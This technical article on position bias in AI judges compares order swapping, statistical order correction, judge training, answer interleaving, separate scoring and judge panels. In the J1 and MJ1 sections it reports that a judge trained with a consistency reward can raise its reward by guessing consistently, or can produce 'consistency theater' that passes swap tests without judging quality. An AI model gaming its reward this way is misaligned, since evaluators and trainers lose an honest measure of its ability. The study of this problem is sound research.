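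The problem arises because the curve that turns quality into a probability isn't a straight line. For example, if every item in one group has a quality of 2 on the logistic scale, the judge accepts 88% of them. If half the items in another group have a quality of 0 and half have 4, the average quality is the same, but the judge accepts only 74%. An evaluator who wants to know the acceptance rate can use these percentages as they are. Li and Ding recommend comparing average quality by fitting a statistical model to the ratings.

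### Agreement across orders and correctness

A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers written in plainer or more elaborate styles. GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict when the order was swapped on only 2.0% of about 4,500 pairs, but about 9% of its verdicts were wrong according to the benchmark's labels.

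Each flipped pair contains one right verdict and one wrong one, so flips account for about 1 of those 9 percentage points. The other errors come from the roughly 8% of pairs on which GPT-6 chose the wrong answer in both orders. Even resolving every flip correctly would raise its accuracy by only about one point.

JEV, a cheaper judge that returns probabilities without written reasoning, flipped on 8.5% of pairs, and about 16% of its verdicts were wrong. By the same arithmetic, it was wrong in both orders on about 12% of pairs, and resolving every flip correctly would raise its accuracy by about 4 points. Some labels may be mistaken, so the true error rates could be lower.

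Swapping the order can't fix a preference for some feature of the answer itself, because the answer keeps that feature in either position. JEV was right 85.4% of the time when the two answers had the same style, but 76.6% when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. Swapping also can't fix a judge's preference for long answers or for its own writing style.

If a tie earns half credit, averaging forced-choice verdicts from both orders also can't be expected to improve accuracy over a single call in random order. When the verdict flips with the order, averaging gives a tie and a single call is right half the time, so both earn half credit on average. Averaging can improve accuracy only if it uses scores or probabilities that show in which order the judge's preference was stronger.

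Wang and colleagues tested score averaging on 80 questions, measuring accuracy against the majority verdict of three human annotators. Each judge scored both answers six times per question, either all in one randomly chosen order or three times in each order. Using both orders raised GPT-4's accuracy from 60.9% to 62.5% and ChatGPT's from 55.6% to 58.7%. These gains amount to one question for GPT-4 and two or three for ChatGPT, so they could be due to chance.

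The full method's gain in accuracy over a single plain verdict was much larger. A single verdict matched the annotators 52.7% of the time for GPT-4 and 44.4% for ChatGPT. Most of the gain came from asking for an explanation before the scores and averaging several samples.

### The averaged verdict can change on a rerun

Averaging one call in each order leaves much of the judge's random variation in place. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured this on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts where the judge already compares every pair in both orders. In three identical runs, GPT-4.1 judged the same answers that GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini had given to 500 prompts.

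GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100 overall in three runs, but an average of 21.2% of prompts changed result (win, loss or tie) between any two runs. The changes largely canceled out. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved toward GPT-4.1 mini and 49 toward o3-mini.

Part of the instability comes from the scoring. The judge chooses from five verdicts, which Yorke converts to numbers from −2 to 2 and averages over the two orders. If the judge gives a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other, the average is half a point, which counts as a win. Counting these cases as ties only slightly reduces the share of prompts whose result changes, from 21.2% to 19.3%.

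A result can be more repeatable without being more useful. When GPT-4.1 gave its verdict without reasoning first, reruns changed only 2% to 7% of outcomes, depending on the other instructions. But with the standard criteria, skipping the reasoning raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. An average of zero can come from two tie verdicts or from two opposite ones, so position bias could have caused some of those ties.

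Repeating the calls in each order therefore helps when labeling a single pair. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a test with ten identical calls per order on each of 80 prompts. One judge gave the same verdict all ten times on 82% of prompts in one order and 76% in the other. The second judge did so on 92.5% of prompts in both orders. Yagubyan recommends repeating trials to reduce noise, randomizing positions to deal with order effects, and reporting the number of randomized trials.

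### A second call or a new pair?

With a budget of 2N calls, an evaluator can judge N pairs in both orders or 2N different pairs once each. Which option is more precise depends on how much information the second verdict on a pair adds to the first.

Let p be the share of pairs that a candidate wins from the first slot and q the share that it wins from the second. Both designs estimate the average, (p + q)/2. Let δ be (p − q)/2, and let v be the average of the two variances, p(1 − p) and q(1 − q). Let c be the covariance of the results in the two orders, which is the share of pairs that the candidate wins both times minus pq. The covariance is positive if a candidate that wins a pair in one order is more likely to win it in the other.

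With N swapped pairs, the variance of the estimated win rate is

(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 2c)/(4N) = (v + c)/(2N).

With 2N new pairs in random order, each result is a win with probability (p + q)/2. The variance of one such result is v + δ², so the variance of the estimate is

(v + δ²)/(2N).

Swapping is therefore more precise only if c is smaller than δ². The covariance c arises because swapping asks about the same pair twice. The δ² term arises because, with random order, a candidate may get the favored slot more often than its rival by chance. Putting the candidate first in exactly half of the new pairs removes the δ² term and leaves a variance of v/(2N). Swapping is then more precise only if the covariance is negative.

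In the invented example with 60 consistent pairs and flips split 30 to 10, X wins 60% from the first slot and 40% from the second, so δ² is 0.01. X wins 30% of pairs in both orders, so the covariance is 0.30 − 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.06. Because the covariance is larger than δ², judging new pairs is better than judging the same pairs in both orders. The table compares this judge with ChatGPT in Wang and colleagues' 2023 test, where Vicuna won 2.5% from the first slot and 82.5% from the second. It shows the variance multiplied by 2N, so lower numbers mean more precise estimates.

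| Design with 2N calls | Formula | Invented judge | ChatGPT in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N pairs, each in both orders | v + c | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 2N new pairs, random order | v + δ² | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 2N new pairs, half in each order | v | 0.24 | 0.08 |

For the invented judge, swapping would need 20% more calls than random order to reach the same precision. For ChatGPT, random order is about three times as variable as swapping, because the verdict depends almost entirely on which slot each answer is in. Even for ChatGPT, judging new pairs, with half in each order, works almost as well as swapping. A judge that hardly ever flips, such as GPT-6 on RM-Bench, mostly repeats its first verdict on the second call.

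*CyclicJudge* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the choice of judge. Some judges tend to score higher than others, and rotating them across the questions gave the lowest variance of any allocation strategy the paper tested, at every budget.

The comparison counts only the judge's calls, but new pairs also need new questions and answers. If a benchmark has only 80 questions, the alternative to swapping is a single call on each, and adding the second call either improves precision or leaves it unchanged.

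Judging both orders is still necessary to measure flips and to label individual pairs. An evaluator who needs both a precise win rate and a measure of the bias can judge a random sample of pairs in both orders and the rest only once, with half of those in each order.

### Balanced, random and fixed orders

The most direct comparison of balanced, random and fixed orders changed the order of rubric options rather than the order of answers. Xu and colleagues had six open models score stories and summaries, which people had also scored, by choosing from a list of score descriptions. Each model rated each text ten times under each of three arrangements. The balanced arrangement put every score in every position equally often, the random one shuffled the list each time, and the fixed one kept the usual order.

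The researchers measured how well the average ratings correlated with human scores. Balanced and random orders gave statistically indistinguishable correlations in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Balanced order beat fixed order in 8 of the 12 and was never detectably worse. The largest gain in correlation was 0.083, for GPT-OSS-20B on summaries.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reordering improves agreement with people only when the judge is strongly biased. This is roughly right, but there are exceptions. Agreement rose by a small but detectable 0.018 on summaries for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased model, and did not rise on stories for Gemma-3-12B, one of the most biased.

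Three balanced orders achieved 70% of the improvement that ten achieved, and five achieved 87%. Repeating the fixed order ten times achieved only 8%, because the models ran without randomness and mostly gave the same rating again.

When a pair gets only two calls, randomly ordering each call will use the same order twice half the time. Using each order once avoids this and takes no more calls, so these results don't mean that random order is as good as balanced order in this case.

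With more than two answers, putting each one in every slot can still leave an order effect. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, give the example of a judge for which A benefits from coming before B, B from coming before C, and C from coming before A. Rotating the list produces ABC, BCA and CAB. Each answer appears once in every slot, but A comes before B in two of the three lists, B before C in two, and C before A in two. Adding the reversed lists cancels the effect.

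A test that uses only the rotated lists can't detect this effect either. Yuan and Yuan show that the total order effect always equals the disagreement visible within a set of orders plus the error left in their average, so comparing the same orders can't reveal that error.

They recommend Williams designs, which balance both the position of each item and which items are next to each other. On multiple-choice questions with six options, six rotations left 13.5% of the order-related variance in Qwen3.8-27B's averaged answers, while six Williams orders left 5.2%. Pairs don't need such a design, because judging both orders covers every possible order.

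### Preferences that go round in a circle

A judge might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. When verdicts are non-transitive in this way, leaderboard rankings depend on which baseline the candidates are compared with. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether judging both orders prevents such verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compared answers from several sets of three models. The researchers took the probability that each judge gave to an answer in each order and averaged the two, treating averages between 0.475 and 0.525 as ties.

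Compared with random order, swapping reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17% to 44%. It helped least when all three models were similar in quality. Swapping slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's share of non-transitive cases, from about 20% to between 21% and 23%. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-3.5-Turbo's much stronger position bias, which made its averaged preferences cluster near 0.5.

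The result for GPT-3.5-Turbo depends on how the study counts ties. The study counts a case as non-transitive if the judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. When the researchers dropped the tie range and looked only at which side of 0.5 the average fell on, swapping cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's non-transitive cases from about 20% to between 1% and 2%. They suspect that the small preferences left after averaging came from other biases, such as favoring longer answers. A judge that always picks the longest answer would be transitive too, so transitive verdicts don't prove good judgment.

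Position bias isn't the only cause of these cycles, but it seems to be the main one for GPT-4-Turbo. When GPT-4-Turbo judged three similar models, its preferences were consistent across orders in all three comparisons on 217 prompts. Its preferences were non-transitive on only one of those prompts, compared with 67 of the others.

In a ranking of 20 models, averaging both orders left no cycles in the overall win rates, while a single call in random order produced at least one. Averaging used four calls per comparison, two in each order, so part of the benefit may have come from the extra calls.

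### Counterbalancing human raters

A model judge's first verdict can affect its second if it judges both orders in the same conversation, but not if it judges them in separate calls, because the second call doesn't include the first. In Li and Ding's batches, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

A person who judges the same pair in both orders may remember it and repeat the earlier choice to be consistent, which would hide an order effect, or may notice something new on the second reading. It is therefore better to show half the raters X first and the other half Y first. Across pairs, each rater should also see each candidate first about equally often, so that one person's strong preference for the first or second position doesn't favor a particular candidate.

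Projects that collect three votes per pair can't divide the orders evenly within a pair, but a two-to-one split still reduces the order effect. Suppose two answers, X and Y, are equally good and each rater independently picks the second slot 60% of the time. If all three raters see X second, X wins the majority vote 64.8% of the time. If two see X second and one sees it first, X wins 55.2% of the time. Alternating which answer appears second more often from pair to pair balances the remaining advantage over the whole study.

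Counterbalancing the order across raters measures their average bias toward the first or second answer, but not how often an individual rater would change their choice if the order were swapped. To estimate that, a study can show each rater a few pairs again after a long gap, some swapped and some in the original order. The pairs repeated in the original order measure how often raters change their choice even without a swap. Raters may still remember their earlier choices, which would make both rates too low.

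## What other corrections are there, and how well do they work?

Judging both orders takes a second call and still understates the difference between two answers. An evaluator can instead estimate the order effect and subtract it, train the judge to ignore order, or change the task so that order matters less. With most of these methods, verdicts flip less often when the answers are swapped, but there is less evidence that the verdicts become more accurate.

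### Estimating the order effect and removing it

DIAL, the method by Cai and colleagues that fits a separate order term for each judge, compares candidate models. It therefore corrects a leaderboard but can't determine which of two answers to a particular question is better.

DIAL first fits the model P(first wins) = σ(d + b) to each judge's verdicts, where d is the first candidate's fitted score minus the second's and b is the judge's order effect. Dropping b leaves σ(d), the chance that the first candidate would win if order had no effect. Averaging the win rates from the two orders gives a different result. When d = 1 and b = 3, the better candidate's average win rate is only 55.1%, while σ(d) is 73.1%. Averaging that candidate's log-odds in the two orders, 4 and −2, does recover the true difference of 1.

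Averaging win rates also makes the gaps between candidates inconsistent, though it doesn't change their ranking. Suppose A is better than B by 1, and B is better than C by 1. With b = 3, the averaged win rates imply a gap of 0.20 between A and B and between B and C, but 0.54 between A and C. No set of scores fits all three gaps.

DIAL then combines the judges. It models each judge's scores as a shared set of consensus scores, multiplied by the judge's sensitivity to them, plus some patterns of disagreement. It then calibrates the result to a limited number of human comparisons. In the simplest version, the human scores are the consensus scores times a single number, which is all the human comparisons have to estimate. That number can widen or narrow the gaps between candidates but can't change their order unless it is negative. A second version fits the human and model verdicts together,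 so the human comparisons can also change the consensus. It sets the models' weight by estimating how well each weighting would predict human comparisons left out of the fit.

Relying on the consensus assumes that people and models agree. With N candidates and n human comparisons, it works better than using the human comparisons alone if the consensus's misfit, measured as extra prediction error per comparison, is below about (N − 2)/(2n). For 20 candidates, the limit is 0.09 with 100 comparisons and 0.009 with 1,000. A flawed consensus therefore helps when there are few human comparisons but becomes harmful as more are collected.

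Cai and colleagues tested DIAL on over 410,000 verdicts from 21 model judges, using three sets of answers that people had also compared. The hardest test used the five judges that most often changed their verdict when the answers were swapped. It kept only 5% of the swapped comparisons and added eight artificial judges that chose the first slot 90% of the time, regardless of which answer was in it. A statistical model that ignored order became much worse at predicting human choices, while DIAL's performance stayed stable. These conditions suit DIAL best. If the data contain every pair in both orders, the slots are already balanced, so DIAL's order term has less to correct.

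The calibration step helps most when there are few human labels. On Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human comparisons alone needed 800 of them to give finite scores in every trial. DIAL agreed well with the held-out human ranking using fewer than that. From 800 comparisons upward, a simpler method that started from the same order-corrected consensus did about as well as DIAL, with a difference of at most 0.013 on Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

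Without swap pairs or similar loops in the comparisons, DIAL can't separate the order term, b, from quality. Even with them, the estimate of b can be infinite. For example, if a judge always chose the first answer, a larger b would always fit its verdicts better.

DIAL also assumes that each judge has one order term for all questions. In a simulation, Cai and colleagues let the term vary between pairs of candidates, with a standard deviation of up to 1. The rank correlation with the true human ranking fell from 0.97 to 0.93, still above the 0.89 from human comparisons alone. But this variation was random and averaged to zero for each judge, which makes it fairly harmless.

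Bias that depends on the question can be worse. Suppose b is 1 on half the questions and −1 on the other half. The fitted order term is zero, so DIAL removes nothing. A candidate that is better by 1 on every question wins 69% of the time from either slot instead of 73%, and its estimated advantage is 0.8 instead of 1. If one candidate also appears first mainly on the questions where the judge favors the first slot, the error helps that candidate. An evaluator who suspects this kind of bias can fit a separate order term for each kind of question if each has enough swapped comparisons.

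The consensus can also vary with the question. On non-English prompts, the consensus fitted to all Chatbot Arena prompts failed a statistical test of how well it matched human choices, but a consensus refitted to those prompts passed.

### Training the judge

The simplest way to train a judge to ignore order is to include each example twice, once in each order, and change the label to match. Wang and colleagues did this in HelpSteer2-Preference when they trained Llama-3.1-70B to explain which of two responses was better. The judge scored 88.1 on RewardBench with the swapped copies and 86.8 without them.

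Most of the gain came from Chat-Hard, a category in which both responses are good. The score there rose from 76.1 to 82.2. The safety score rose by 1.4 points, but the scores for ordinary chat and reasoning fell slightly. A weaker position bias would be expected to improve results on close pairs. However, the copies also doubled the training data, and the researchers measured accuracy but not flips.

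In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B to write out its reasoning and then a verdict. They trained it on 22,000 synthetic pairs in which one answer was deliberately worse, so they needed no human labels. The usual reward is 1 for a correct verdict, and *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes rewarding only the final verdict as the dominant method. J1 adds a consistency reward, which is 1 only if the judge's verdict is correct in both orders of the answers.

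The table shows results on PPE Correctness and flip rates on JudgeBench. PPE Correctness has about 12,700 pairs from tasks with checkable answers. The third column is what *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) calls consistent accuracy.

| Version of the 8B judge | PPE flip rate | PPE, right in both orders | PPE accuracy, average of the orders | JudgeBench flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
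| Before training | 44.1% | 30.2% | 54.4% | 37.4% |
| Trained on one random order | 36.7% | 38.3% | 58.0% | 32.9% |
| Trained on both orders | 36.8% | 39.1% | 58.8% | 27.7% |
| Consistency reward | 28.7% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 26.0% |

On the larger test, training on both orders didn't reduce flips, but the consistency reward reduced them by 8 points, and the judge was right in both orders more often. Its average accuracy didn't improve, because the share of pairs it got right in neither order also rose, from 21.5% to 27.3%.

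The reward can explain this. When a judge can't tell which answer is better, always choosing the first slot earns nothing, because it is right in exactly one order. If the judge picks the same answer in both orders, even for an irrelevant reason, it earns the reward about half the time. It can therefore increase its reward by guessing consistently, without getting better at recognizing quality.

On JudgeBench, the judge trained on both orders was 12 points more accurate with the pairs in one order than in the other. With the consistency reward, the gap was just as large but in the opposite direction, so training may have reversed the judge's slot preference instead of removing it. J1's main models, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, use both orders of each pair but not the consistency reward.

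In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) extended the idea to a judge of images and text. Their judge writes notes on the two responses before scoring them. During training, they swapped the responses, relabeled the notes to match, and had the judge rewrite only its evaluation and scores. The judge earned a consistency reward if it still preferred the same response. Before they added this reward, the judge chose the first response about twice as often as the second, a gap of about 33 percentage points. Afterward, the choices were close to even.

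MJ1 reached 77.0% accuracy on a benchmark of multimodal judgments, but Kumar and colleagues didn't train a version without the consistency reward to measure its effect. The swap test also keeps the notes that the judge wrote in the original order, so it can miss a bias in how the judge first read the responses. They acknowledge that a judge might learn "consistency theater", meaning reasoning that passes the test without depending on the images.

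Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, changed the order, length or format of the answers and trained the judge to prefer judgments unaffected by the change over judgments influenced by it. Leaving out this training stage lowered agreement with human labels from 76.8% to 75.7% on one test set, and agreement with reference labels by 1 to 3 points on two others. The stage also targeted several other biases, so its benefit can't be credited to order alone.

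### Interleaving the answers

*Split and Merge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents PORTIA, a method that breaks up the answers so that neither comes entirely first. It divides each answer into three segments of similar length, cutting only at sentence boundaries. The judge reads the first segment of each answer, then the second of each, then the third. PORTIA runs this comparison in both orders and accepts the verdict if it is the same both times. If it isn't, PORTIA looks for the cuts that give matching segments the most words in common and tries both orders again.

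When judges only named the better answer, consistency rose from 93% to 97% for GPT-4, from 78% to 89% for GPT-3.5, and from 28% to 83% for Claude 2. Part of this gain could come from giving inconsistent pairs a second attempt. A judge that chose at random would be consistent on half the pairs after one attempt and on three-quarters after two.

Li and colleagues also compared the verdicts of three models, all now obsolete, with the majority view of five people on 80 questions. Agreement rose from 60% to 65% (four questions) for GPT-4, from 55% to 64% for GPT-3.5, and from 6% to 48% for Claude 2. Claude 2's initial 6% is far worse than guessing, so inconsistent verdicts probably counted as disagreements, and much of its increase may only mean that more of its verdicts were consistent. Coding questions made up the largest share of the remaining failures, perhaps because code is harder to cut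 into meaningful pieces.

### Scoring each answer alone

If the judge sees only one answer at a time, the order of the pair can't affect its score. The main drawback is that two answers of different quality can get the same score. In HelpSteer2-Preference, when people had given two responses equal helpfulness ratings, they still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained a version of J1 that scores each answer separately from 0 to 10, using the same pairs as for the pairwise version. The 8B scoring judge was right on 53.8% of PPE pairs and gave equal scores on 9.4%, while the pairwise judge was right in both orders on 39.1%. The researchers concluded that separate scoring works better by this stricter measure, called consistent accuracy. But the measure gives no credit when the pairwise judge changes its verdict with the order, even though one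 of the two verdicts is right. If these flips and ties each count as half a success, separate scoring has no clear advantage.

| Judge and test | Pairwise, average of both orders | Separate scores, ties as half |
|---|---|---|
| J1 8B, PPE | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| J1 8B, JudgeBench | 57.3% | 61.7% |
| J1 70B, PPE | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| J1 70B, JudgeBench | 70.8% | 68.3% |

The differences on JudgeBench go in opposite directions and could be due to chance. These judges seem to lose little accuracy when they score answers separately. Averaging several scores per answer reduces ties further but requires more calls.

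Reward models avoid most ties because they give continuous scores instead of whole numbers. Wang and colleagues trained several from the same base model and responses as their pairwise judge. The reward models scored 91.5 to 94.1 on RewardBench, compared with 88.1 for the judge that wrote justifications and 90.0 for a version that only named the winner. A reward model can't learn a preference for one position from human comparisons, because its input doesn't include the answers' positions. Any human verdicts based on order still add noise to its training labels.

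Separate scoring also introduces its own errors. Li and colleagues had a model score answers on three different scales and found that the scores didn't convert neatly from one scale to another. The order of the score descriptions in the prompt can also affect the result. Yang and colleagues measured how often judges reached the same conclusion when scoring answers separately as when comparing them. Eight existing judges did so only 46% to 61% of the time, and FairJudge, which Yang and colleagues had trained for this, did so 65.5% of the time. Switching to separate scores is therefore likely to change many verdicts, including some that didn't depend on order.

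### Panels of judges

A panel of judges reduces position bias only if its members favor different slots. The three judges in the BayesJudge tests, for example, would choose the first of two equally good summaries about 1%, 24% and 45% of the time. If they voted independently, the majority would choose it 11% of the time, which is further from an even split than the members' average of 23% and much further than the least biased member's 45%. By contrast, a panel whose members chose the first summary 30%, 50% and 70% of the time would choose it half the time.

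Cai and colleagues found that order terms varied widely in size and direction among their 21 judges, so it is possible to assemble a panel whose order preferences balance out. But the evaluator first has to measure those preferences on the task at hand.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends showing the answers to different judges in different orders, which takes no extra calls. If the most biased of the three BayesJudge judges saw the summaries in the opposite order from the other two, each summary would win between 42% and 58% of the time. Splitting the orders works best when the judges in the two groups are about equally biased. Otherwise the evaluator should also alternate which group sees which order.

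### Cost and evidence

The table compares these methods with judging both orders and with PINE, which changes how a model handles order internally.

| Method | Extra calls per pair | Access to the model | Human labels | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging both orders | one | verdicts only | none | accuracy and consistency |
| DIAL | one on the swapped pairs | verdicts only | some, for calibration | agreement with human choices and rankings |
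| Training on swapped copies | none | training | labeled pairs, which can be synthetic | accuracy and consistency |
| Consistency reward | none | training | labeled pairs, which can be synthetic | accuracy and consistency |
| PORTIA | one to three | verdicts only | none | mainly consistency |
| Separate scores | one | scores only | none | accuracy and ties |
| Panel | one per added judge | verdicts only | none | mainly rankings, after removing order effects |
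| PINE | none, but about twice the time | internals | none | accuracy |

As the number of candidates grows, scoring each answer separately takes fewer calls than comparing every pair. With 20 answers, it takes 20 calls instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair once.

An order-term model such as DIAL is the only kind of method that can correct verdicts already collected without a second call on every pair. It requires a record of which answer came first.
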